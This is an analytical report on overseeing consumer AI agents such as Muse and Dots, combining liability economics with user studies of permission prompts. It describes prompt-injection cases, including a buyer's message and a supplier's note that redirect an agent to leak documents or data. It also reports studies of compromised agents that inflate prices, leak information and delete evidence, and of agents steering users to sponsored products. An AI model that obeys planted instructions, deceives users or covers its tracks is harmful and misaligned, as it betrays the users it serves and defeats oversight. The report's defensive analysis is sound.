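# Who Oversees an AI Agent When Its User Cannot Judge the Risks

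## What it means to oversee an agent for someone else

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or buying goods, for a person called the end user. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), agents differ from earlier software because they act directly on the outside world, whereas a chatbot interacts only with its user, and because they can handle instructions that leave most of the details open. Overseeing an agent means being able to examine it, or an action it is about to take, and to stop it. The makers of consumer agents leave much of this job to end users, who usually have no training for it. The job could instead go to a software store, a certifying body, an insurer, the company that sets the agent's default limits, or a second AI system.

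Consumer agents of this kind reached a large audience in autumn 2026. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States that September, free for most uses and aimed at people with no technical experience. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, as Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from internal data, that a few weeks after launch just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in some way. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later told analysts that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily. More than a quarter of engaged users had bought something through it, and the average purchase was above $200, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*.

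The number of people using OpenAI's rival product, Dots, is harder to estimate. Dots opened in September to subscribers paying $100 a month and on 2 December to those paying $20, and it reached the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area the same week, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). ChatGPT, the service that contains Dots, has more than 100 million paying subscribers. That total sets an upper limit on the number of Dots users but doesn't show how many there are. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, adds that it includes both consumer and business plans and that OpenAI has not said how many subscribers each has.

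### Selling a car

One of the tasks Meta suggests for Muse is selling a car for more money. Suppose the owner of an old hatchback gives her agent only that instruction. The agent then has to make a series of decisions, and she would need some knowledge to judge the risk of each one.

The first thing to oversee is access. Muse users choose which apps to connect and how much the agent may do in each, such as only reading their mail or also sending it. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so even an agent that can only read a mailbox has a way into other accounts. An owner who does not know this will think read-only access is the cautious setting.

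She may also want an add-on, a set of third-party instructions or code that extends what the agent can do. Many agent makers call it a skill. One might post advertisements to a car marketplace, and another might look up prices. Dots, for example, can already use more than 10,000 plugins, including Gmail, Slack and Instacart, and can draw on the data in those services, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*. To judge an add-on from an unknown author, the owner would have to know who wrote it, what it tells the agent to do, and whether the author has changed it since. Reading the file might not be enough, even if she thought to do it, because a harmful instruction in plain English can look much like a helpful one.

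Then the agent writes the advertisement, and whoever oversees it has to check which details a thief could use, whether the photograph shows the owner's house number, and whether the agent has described the car as accident-free because she never mentioned the accident. The website may also prohibit agents. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. A car marketplace could do the same, and an owner who has not read its terms would find out when she lost her account.

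Replies from strangers carry a different risk, called prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page, email or file makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because the agent's language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's message as text in the same input, and has no fully reliable way to tell which one to obey. A stranger might ask about the car's mileage and then, further down the message, instruct any AI assistant reading it to send a scan of the registration document and the owner's home address "for verification". A human seller would probably find that odd, but an agent may treat it as one more step in selling the car.

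Finally, the owner needs to know what similar cars sell for so that she can judge an offer. Before handing over the keys, she also needs to know whether the buyer can still reverse the payment after driving away.

### Where the user's judgment fails

The owner can make a mistake when she chooses the agent or an add-on, when she approves an action, and when she later tries to tell whether anything bad happened. A remedy for one of these mistakes may not prevent the others.

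A bad choice at the start does harm that is hard to notice. If the pricing add-on comes from a dealer who wants to buy cars cheaply, every estimate it returns will be low, and the owner will approve a poor offer in good faith. Being careful later does not help her much, because she would be relying on information that is already wrong.

The usual safeguard at the moment of action is the permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* similarly describes a dot that notices a price drop on a television and starts a refund request "once you approve". Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026) that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval. Both companies have therefore kept the end user as the last check on some of the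 actions that matter most.

Axios reports that Meta's executives are concerned about approval fatigue, in which people who must approve every small action start to approve by reflex. Meta's response is to keep prompts for sensitive actions and let previously authorised, lower-risk ones go ahead. Fewer prompts may well reduce fatigue, but they don't help a user who doesn't understand the risks. "Send registration document to buyer?" is a clear question, but a fully alert owner could still answer it wrongly because the prompt describes the action without explaining the risk.

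Recognising harm afterwards may be the hardest of all. If the agent sells the car for $900 less than a better agent would have got, nothing in the sale looks wrong. If a fraudster uses the registration document four months later, the owner has little reason to connect the two events. Meta gives Muse users an audit trail of everything the agent has done and plans to do, and Dots users can now watch running tasks and stop them. Such records are valuable to users who know what a bad entry looks like, but others will mostly see a list of plausible steps. People do not complain about harm they have not noticed, so an overseer that waits for complaints will miss much of it.

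### The parties and the five arrangements

Even a simple task for an end user involves several companies. The provider builds the agent or offers it to her; here that is Meta or OpenAI. A platform is a store or similar service through which she gets the agent or its add-ons. A payment company moves the money and can also help protect her card details. For example, Muse can pay through Link, a service built by the payments firm Stripe, which issues a one-time card so that the real card details stay hidden. An insurer takes on a defined risk for a premium. A certifier is an outside body that tests a product or company against a written standard. An intermediary is any company between the user and the agent's effects, such as an app store, a bank, a card network or the provider itself.

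Chan and colleagues include the last two parties in their scheme. They suggest that an insurance company might assume responsibility for some of an agent's actions. They also suggest that certificates could show the people and systems dealing with an agent which tools it can reach, what data it collects and how much autonomy it has. Their proposal covers revoking the claims in a certificate too, which matters for a product that changes often.

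Five arrangements use these parties to take some of the checking away from the user.

| Arrangement | Who checks what | When | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform review | A store or platform checks an agent or add-on | Before listing, after listing, or both | Refuses or removes the software |
| Certification | An outside body checks a product or company against a written standard | Before it awards a mark, and again if the scheme demands it | Withholds or withdraws the mark |
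| Insurer requirement | An insurer checks whether its customer has certain safeguards | Before cover begins, and usually at renewal | Refuses cover or charges more |
| Default policy | An intermediary fixes the limits and permissions that apply unless the user changes them | In advance, with effect on every later action | Software blocks what falls outside the limits |
| Supervisory agent | A separate AI system checks another agent's proposed actions | Just before each action | Allows, blocks or escalates the action |

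The powers in the last column differ considerably. A store can block an add-on for all its customers. A certifier can only withdraw its mark, and the product stays on sale unless a law, a store or a buyer requires certification. An insurer can influence the agent only indirectly, through the price of cover. A default policy can be strict, such as a spending cap or an email permission that expires when the car is sold, but the user can usually loosen it, and she may do so because she does not see why it is there. Muse already has a supervisory agent, Sentinel, between it and the internet. But when such a system refers a decision to the user, the decision goes back to the person who could not judge it.

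The arrangements also address different failures. Platform review and certification mainly help people choose an agent or add-on. Default policies and supervisory agents help when the agent acts. An insurance policy can pay for harm afterwards, but somebody must first recognise the harm and make a claim.

The five arrangements may not be independent, because one company can be responsible for several of them. Meta builds Muse, sets its default permissions and supplies Sentinel, so a mistake in Meta's view of what counts as low-risk could affect all three. Combining the roles also has an advantage, because the provider can see far more of what its agent does than an outside certifier can.

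### Four tests for an overseer

The car owner has every reason to care about the sale because she bears the loss, but she lacks the knowledge to judge the risks. Moving oversight to an expert can reverse the problem, since the expert may understand the danger but lose nothing if it occurs. Four tests follow from this and apply to each of the five arrangements.

Overseers differ in which risks they can see. A store can examine a pricing add-on before listing it, but not the message that a fraudulent buyer will send next month. A supervisory agent might catch that message without knowing that the add-on's author is a car dealer.

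**Does the overseer lose money when the user is harmed?** Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and take a percentage of the commerce that passes through it, according to Сизов. Meta would therefore earn money from completed transactions, including some that the user regrets. But it also hopes to earn from the same users for years, and a reputation for bad purchases would cost it money, at least where users notice the purchases were bad.

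**Does the overseer keep checking after approval?** Agents keep changing after they are approved. In November OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks among different underlying models, some cheaper to run than its top model, and later that month it released two more, as Forlini describes. An assessor who finished reviewing Dots in October would have examined a product that worked differently a few weeks later. Add-ons can change with even less notice.

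**Is the user compensated when the overseer fails?** No check catches everything, so it matters who pays for the losses that get through. Link's protections for Muse purchases cover damaged or lost items, price drops and returns, on eligible purchases. These benefit shoppers but offer little to someone whose agent sold a car too cheaply or sent a document to a thief. Training the model better does not fill this gap either, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, work on an AI system's own behaviour cannot, by its nature, provide accountability or recourse once harm has occurred.

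### Why app stores and card payments are relevant

Muse and Dots have been on the market for about three months, so no one has a long-term record of their losses, and some of the arrangements in the table barely exist for agents yet. Much of the evidence has to come from older markets in which ordinary people had similar trouble judging the risks. Phone owners cannot read an app's code, and cardholders cannot inspect the security of a shop's website. In both cases an intermediary took over part of the judgment for long enough to leave records of what went wrong.

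Chan and colleagues compare work on the AI model itself to driver training, and safeguards outside the model to traffic lights and speed cameras. They also compare outside safeguards to web browsers that flag sites without HTTPS, the standard for encrypted connections. The person who sees the warning doesn't need to understand encryption. These analogies show that outside safeguards can spare people from having to be experts, but not that any particular safeguard will work on agents.

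How well the older evidence applies to agents depends on what it measures. Inspection records probably apply least well. A reviewer who tests an ordinary app learns a fair amount about what it will do next week, but an agent's behaviour depends on instructions and messages that nobody has written yet. Findings about people should apply better, since the people who ignore warnings on their phones are the same people who approve agents' requests. Evidence about who bears a loss may apply best, because a bank that must refund a fraudulent payment has a reason to prevent the next one, whether the fraudster deceived a cardholder or her agent.

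## What economic and legal theory predicts

A rule about who bears a loss only partly determines who will try to prevent it. A store that gives no refunds may have other reasons to be careful, and a developer with no money may ignore even a large liability. Economists and legal scholars worked out most of the relevant theory between 1970 and 1986, using examples such as used cars, surgery and nuclear power plants. This theory gives fairly definite predictions about who would oversee an AI agent well.

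### When buyers cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Only the owners of used cars know which ones are bad, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars then prefer to keep them, which lowers the average quality on sale and the price buyers will offer. In Akerlof's numerical example, the value of a car to its owner is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times that, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no cars are sold.

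Something similar could happen to agents. A developer who spends heavily on defences against prompt injection has to recover the cost, but buyers will not pay extra for those defences if they can't tell a defended agent from an undefended one. Akerlof describes several institutions that help. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less, and a licence indicates skill. Certification works like a licence. Platform review works partly like a licence and partly like a brand, since a store that lists bad add-ons may lose customers.

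Akerlof's argument also covers insurance, where applicants often know their own health better than the insurer does. As premiums rise, healthier people drop out and the remaining customers cost more to cover. This process, called adverse selection, could undermine both insurer requirements and certification if the riskiest developers are the most eager to apply. But the argument assumes that applicants know how risky they are. An add-on author who plans a theft knows this, while the provider of a new agent may know little more about the agent's future losses than the insurer does.

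Akerlof's car buyer learns the car's quality after driving it for a while. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence" for qualities that a buyer cannot evaluate even in normal use. Their example is the removal of an appendix, which is worth doing only if the organ is diseased. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast such goods with clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it.

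Fraud is especially tempting when the same expert decides what a customer needs and then supplies it. An agent is in this position if it tells a car owner what her car is worth and then sells it for her. A brand name gives her little protection, because she can't punish a poor result she hasn't noticed. This favours checks that come before the harm, such as platform review, default policies and supervisory agents. It also suggests that a supervisory agent from a different company could give a useful second opinion.

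### Who should bear the loss

*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed putting the cost of an accident on the party best placed to compare that cost with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. Legal scholars call this party the cheapest cost avoider. The idea can conflict with ordinary notions of blame. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* gives the example of a polluting factory and a nearby household. The factory usually knows the most about its operations and has the most control over them, which is a reason to make it pay whether or not it was careless. But if the household could avoid the harm more cheaply by moving, the principle might require the household to move even though it did nothing wrong.

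For an agent selling a car, the cheapest cost avoider changes with the risk. A store can review a pricing add-on once for everyone who installs it. The provider is better placed to stop a hostile message from a buyer by building a supervisory agent or restricting what the agent can send. The payment company knows whether a buyer can reverse a payment. The owner knows about the accident she forgot to mention, so the cheapest precaution may be for the agent to ask her. The principle is therefore relevant to all five arrangements but doesn't show that any one of them is best for every risk.

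The cheapest cost avoider may be a company that did not commit the wrong and gained little from it. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) studied liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. An add-on store can refuse to list malicious software, and a payment company can refuse to serve the software's author. A certifier is a gatekeeper only where a store, an insurer or the law requires its certification.

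Gatekeeping also fails if the wrongdoer can bypass the gatekeeper. If one store rejects an author's file, the author might offer it on a website, and a user who wants it may well install it from there. It is hard to show that gatekeeper liability is justified under the test in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which requires that, alongside direct liability for individuals and companies, it deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives.

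Gatekeepers can also become too powerful. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes large firms, including Facebook, that must police other businesses by reserving the right to inspect them and punishing violations. This can help regulators who lack resources, but a badly designed system gives the firm broad authority without accountability.

### Whether a store will review an add-on

Suppose a store is about to list an add-on that 1,000 people will install. Two per cent of add-ons are harmful, and a harmful one costs each user $200. The expected loss without review is 1,000 × 0.02 × $200, or $4,000. A review costs $3,000 and catches 90% of harmful add-ons. It is worth doing because it avoids $3,600 in expected losses, $600 more than it costs.

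No single user would pay $3,000 for the review, because it would save her only $3.60 on average. The 1,000 users could split the cost at $3 each, but they are strangers with no easy way to arrange that. The store could arrange one review for all of them, but if it bears only 10% of their losses, it would spend $3,000 to save $360, so it will not do it. It would break even only if it bore about 83% of the losses ($3,000/$3,600). It could instead charge users for the review, but only if they could tell a careful store from a careless one, which is again the problem Akerlof described.

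The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last two rows, some harmed users also leave the store, and the store loses $200 in future profit for each user who leaves.

| Assumption changed | User losses avoided | Overall gain after paying for review | Store's gain after paying for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,600 | $600 | −$2,640 |
| 10,000 users | $36,000 | $33,000 | $600 |
| 1% of add-ons are harmful | $1,800 | −$1,200 | −$2,820 |
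| Review catches 50% | $2,000 | −$1,000 | −$2,800 |
| Review costs $300 | $3,600 | $3,300 | $60 |
| Store bears 90% of losses | $3,600 | $600 | $240 |
| A quarter of harmed users leave | $3,600 | $600 | −$1,740 |
| Three quarters of harmed users leave | $3,600 | $600 | $60 |

This review is worthwhile for any add-on with more than about 830 users, but a store that bears 10% of losses will pay for it only if the add-on has more than about 8,300. Such a store would most neglect the users of add-ons between those sizes.

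A store that bears only a small share of the losses may still choose to pay for a cheap check. An automated scan that cost $100 and caught only 40% of harmful add-ons would avoid $1,600 in losses. The store's own losses would fall by $160, so it would run the scan voluntarily. The overall gain would be $1,500, more than the thorough review produces.

Reputation can replace liability in this example, but only if about 73% of harmed users notice, blame the store and leave. That might happen if the add-on emptied their bank accounts, but it is much less likely if the add-on gave slightly low prices for used cars, because almost nobody would find out.

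The example also leaves out false alarms. If the review wrongly rejects 5% of harmless add-ons, and each would have been worth more than about $12 to each of its users, the $600 gain disappears.

Theory shows which quantities matter here, but someone has to measure how many harmful add-ons a review catches, what it costs, and how many users leave after being harmed. If the true catch rate is below 75%, this $3,000 review costs more than it saves, even for a store that bears every loss. An author who can change an add-on after approval may push the rate well below what the store measured on the day of the review.

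### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

If a harmful add-on does $200,000 of damage, its author is the obvious person to pay, but an author with $5,000 in the bank has little to fear from a court. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000.

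In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss if one happens. The efficient amount of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral party whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are low enough it takes none.

Overseers may also be unable to pay for the losses they are liable for, which weakens their reason to prevent them. A small store might be legally liable for all of its users' losses, but if it owns only $20,000 and users could lose $200,000, it has the same reason to review add-ons as a rich store that bears 10% of the loss.

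Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a party that takes proper care owes nothing. If the law treated the $3,000 review as proper care, a store that did the review would escape the whole $4,000 of expected liability, including the part from harmful add-ons that the review misses. Review would then save the store money if it bore more than 75% of losses, down from 83%. The rule strengthens the store's incentive to review, but users harmed by an add-on that the review missed would get nothing from the store.

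Insurance could provide the missing money, but parties with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. In Shavell's model, people who buy cover take efficient care if the insurer can see how careful they are and price accordingly. If the insurer can't see this, cover may make them less careful, because they no longer bear the full cost of an accident.

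Shavell notes that insurers can check an installed safety device more easily than behaviour. For agents, this suggests that insurer requirements would work best for safeguards such as a spending cap or an activity log. An insurer would find it harder to see how seriously a provider investigates a strange report from a user. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion about compulsory insurance, and adds that such rules may shut out some parties with low assets who ought to take part, probably including many add-on authors.

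### Legal duties toward people who cannot judge

In law, a principal is a person who has someone else act for them. Principals often know less than the people acting for them, and the law deals with this in more than one way.

A fiduciary duty requires the person acting to put the principal's interests ahead of their own. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, give the example of an estate agent, who cannot represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. They want the same duty to apply to AI agents. An agent booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that suited the traveller, even if another airline offered the agent's developer a kickback. They answer the objection that loyalty is too hard to specify in such complex systems by arguing that if a company can't ensure its agent acts in good faith, that is a reason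 not to deploy it.

The duty of loyalty suits credence goods fairly well because it does not depend on the principal judging quality. Courts can generally make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profit, such as a kickback, even when the principal can't prove a loss. But someone still has to discover the kickback, and loyalty does not make an agent competent. An agent with no conflict of interest could still send a registration document to a thief.

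The learned intermediary doctrine in American drug law relies on an expert between the maker and the user. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn about a prescription drug's risks by adequately warning the doctor, who understands the warning and knows the patient. The patient does not need to interpret a technical leaflet, and can sue the doctor for prescribing carelessly.

Consumer agents have no obvious equivalent of the doctor. A store has information about the add-on but not about the person installing it. A supervisory agent might have both, but it cannot pay damages, and the company behind it may be the provider that owed the warning. If a provider could meet its duty to warn just by informing a store, the user might lose a claim against the provider without gaining one against the store. Courts have also limited the doctrine when a manufacturer bypasses the expert. In *Perez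 v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let it protect a drug company that had advertised directly to consumers. Meta also markets Muse directly to consumers.

### Agents that serve the platform

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that agents run by large platforms will tend to serve the platforms. Unlike a lawyer, who represents one side, a platform deals with both buyers and sellers, sets the terms between them and takes a commission. An agent gives the platform more power over its users because it learns about them in detail, can favour the platform's own products or those of its advertisers, and becomes harder to leave as its knowledge of them grows. Users who delegate their shopping also lose the habit of checking for themselves. Kapoor and colleagues expect such agents to dominate by default, because platforms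 already have the users, the data and the money to buy or obstruct rivals.

Owens and Law cite some evidence for the mechanism. In a study by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton, AI models with advertising incentives steered users to more expensive sponsored products in most cases, sometimes at twice the price of an identical alternative. The study does not show that Muse or Dots does this. Owens and Law also report that shoppers who used Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. This is weaker evidence of steering, since people planning a large shop may be more likely to use an assistant.

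Kapoor and colleagues propose instead an "agent advocate" that the user controls and that acts only for her. It could run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They want public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, along with open technical standards and rules against platforms shutting out competitors. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* similarly distinguishes agents that "work for you" from agents that "work on you", and says builders will have to prove their systems' loyalty.

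Proving that an agent is independent is a serious difficulty. A user who can't judge whether an agent is safe probably can't judge whether it is independent either, so the market for independent agents could have its own lemons problem. Users may also lose other protections by choosing an independent agent. An agent running privately on one person's computer cannot spot a fraud pattern across millions of accounts, and a small developer is more likely than Meta to be unable to pay for the harm its agent causes. The case for independent agents may therefore be strongest when they act as a check on a platform's agent, or when they are certified and insured and compete with it.

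### A right to use an agent

An independent agent is useless on a website that bans agents, as Resy does. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an agent may operate a user's account. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use her account, but only in ways that she is already allowed to. The proxy always acts in her name, and she can revoke its authority.

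One model compares three regimes for deciding when a platform must admit a user's AI agent. If the platform can refuse any agent, users and agent providers invest too little, because they expect the platform to demand a share of the value once they depend on it. If the user has an unconditional right to delegate, the provider invests more but bears only part of the risk it creates for the platform and other people. Under the third regime, "Certified Delegation", the platform must admit an agent whose expected risk is below a published threshold and may refuse any other.

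In a simulation by Zhang and Xu, welfare fell short of the ideal by 19.5% when the platform had control, 17.5% when the user did and 9.5% under certification. Certification beat both other regimes in 13 of 14 variants. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and do not present the results as estimates of any real market. Moving from platform control to certification raises welfare by 1.08 units in the model, but only 0.023 of that comes from lower expected risk costs. The model is therefore mainly an argument that certification encourages investment, and provides little evidence of how much harm certification would prevent.

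Zhang and Xu also consider who should certify agents. A platform knows its own systems best but may use safety as an excuse to exclude rivals, and a government body may be too slow. They favour independent auditors under public oversight, at least where the platform competes with the agents it would certify.

Their proposed division of liability applies a principle close to Calabresi's, placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk, though it does not follow from the model. The agent's provider would be liable for unsafe automation under its control, actions the user did not authorise, privacy breaches and missing logs. The host platform would be liable for arbitrarily excluding certified agents and for negligent security. A certifier would be liable for corruption, unmanaged conflicts of interest, grossly negligent reviews, ignoring its own procedures, or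 failing to update its standards after a risk became known. High-risk providers might have to hold insurance or post a bond.

Limiting the certifier's liability to gross negligence is a weakness, because a certifier that followed its procedures but worked somewhat carelessly might owe nothing and so have little financial reason to do better. The user's share of liability is also a concern. She would be responsible for "knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations", but the car owner asked to approve sending her registration document might read the warning, misunderstand the danger and carry on. If a court counted that as knowingly overriding it, she would bear the loss because of the same lack of expertise that made outside oversight necessary.

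## Experiments on users who approve an agent's actions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the largest experiment so far on whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had normally asked users to approve commands. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that most individual and team subscribers would instead start in "auto mode", in which a supervisory agent reviews each command in the user's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) cites the experiment in support of the change. In October the company extended the default to most Claude apps, so a result about coding now supports a policy that also covers many people who don't code.

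### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Auto mode then judged the same 1,053 commands.

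The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check mattered most.

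Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Showing people fewer prompts might keep their block rate closer to 17%, which is still poor. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, in which case a long period with few prompts might help more.

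### How much the result proves

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison and published the result in a product announcement. The announcement does not report the false alarm rate, the share of harmless commands blocked, for either the testers or auto mode in this experiment. This rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The testers were not working on their own projects either. Someone using a company's test environment has little to lose and might click through a command that they would stop on their own laptop, so 13.6% could be too low. But the testers were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous, so ordinary users facing subtler risks could do worse. Chance is a smaller concern, because with 1,053 testers the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. That margin doesn't cover these differences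 between the experiment and real use.

Anthropic reports that in real use, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users' responses to plans are more informative. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse an agent when they have an opinion about what it proposes. But a user may reject a plan because she wanted something else, so the figure doesn't show that people can spot dangerous plans.

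Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permissions. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. The two groups are different people, but the gap between their results is a reason not to rely on how careful users say they are.

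Of the 107 participants, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This preference is sensible for a folder of code, but less so for a mailbox that receives password-reset links.

### Users outside the software industry

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most direct test of ordinary users. Yan recruited 113 Americans who did not work in software and had them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, all described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond them.

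Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for overreach, had nothing to do except supervise, and could understand each prompt.

However, some approvals may have been reasonable, because overreach is not always harmful. In this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were away. About 35% let it read their private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

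For a second group, an AI model checked the actions first. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants then approved the overreach 46% of the time. Users can therefore approve nearly half of the overreach that a supervisory agent correctly refers to them, at least when they see only a neutral description of the action.

The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and blocked only about 40% of overreach. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent prompts the user, and these participants usually approved the action when the prompt arrived. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control. Nobody had real money or data at stake, so people might be more careful with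 their own accounts. They might also become less careful after months of prompts.

### When the agent or the website misleads the user

Yan's assistant described its overreach honestly. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. For example, a travel agent inflated one price to steer the user towards a preferred vendor, and an email agent leaked information and then deleted the evidence. Among participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual.

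Technical expertise did not help. The rate was 6.8% for participants with advanced IT or coding skills and 9.6% for the others. Most participants had degrees and used AI often, so the sample doesn't represent the public, but the results give no reason to think that training users in computing would solve the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focused on the quality of the agent's work and assumed it was honest.

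A website can also mislead both the agent and its user. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied designs that manipulate people's choices, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. People overseeing Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. In the ticked-box task, 80% of those overseeing Operator avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of those working alone.

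This is the best evidence here for human oversight, though only about 11 people did each task under each condition. Participants often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. They also tended to look only where the agent had looked. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A car owner who sees only the offer her agent has picked could approve it without learning there was a better one.

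### Whether better prompts would help

Approval prompts may be more at fault than the users who don't read them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including by deleting them or leaking passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without individual approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups.

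The uninformative prompts showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show. People post about failures they notice, so the reports are better evidence of how prompts fail than of how often they fail.

In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Later work on browser warnings found that a warning's design strongly affected whether people heeded it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) draw on this research in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* and test whether better design can also help users who approve an agent's actions.

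In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. They showed requests like this to 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

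| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

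Better prompts helped, mostly by giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log could be anything from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

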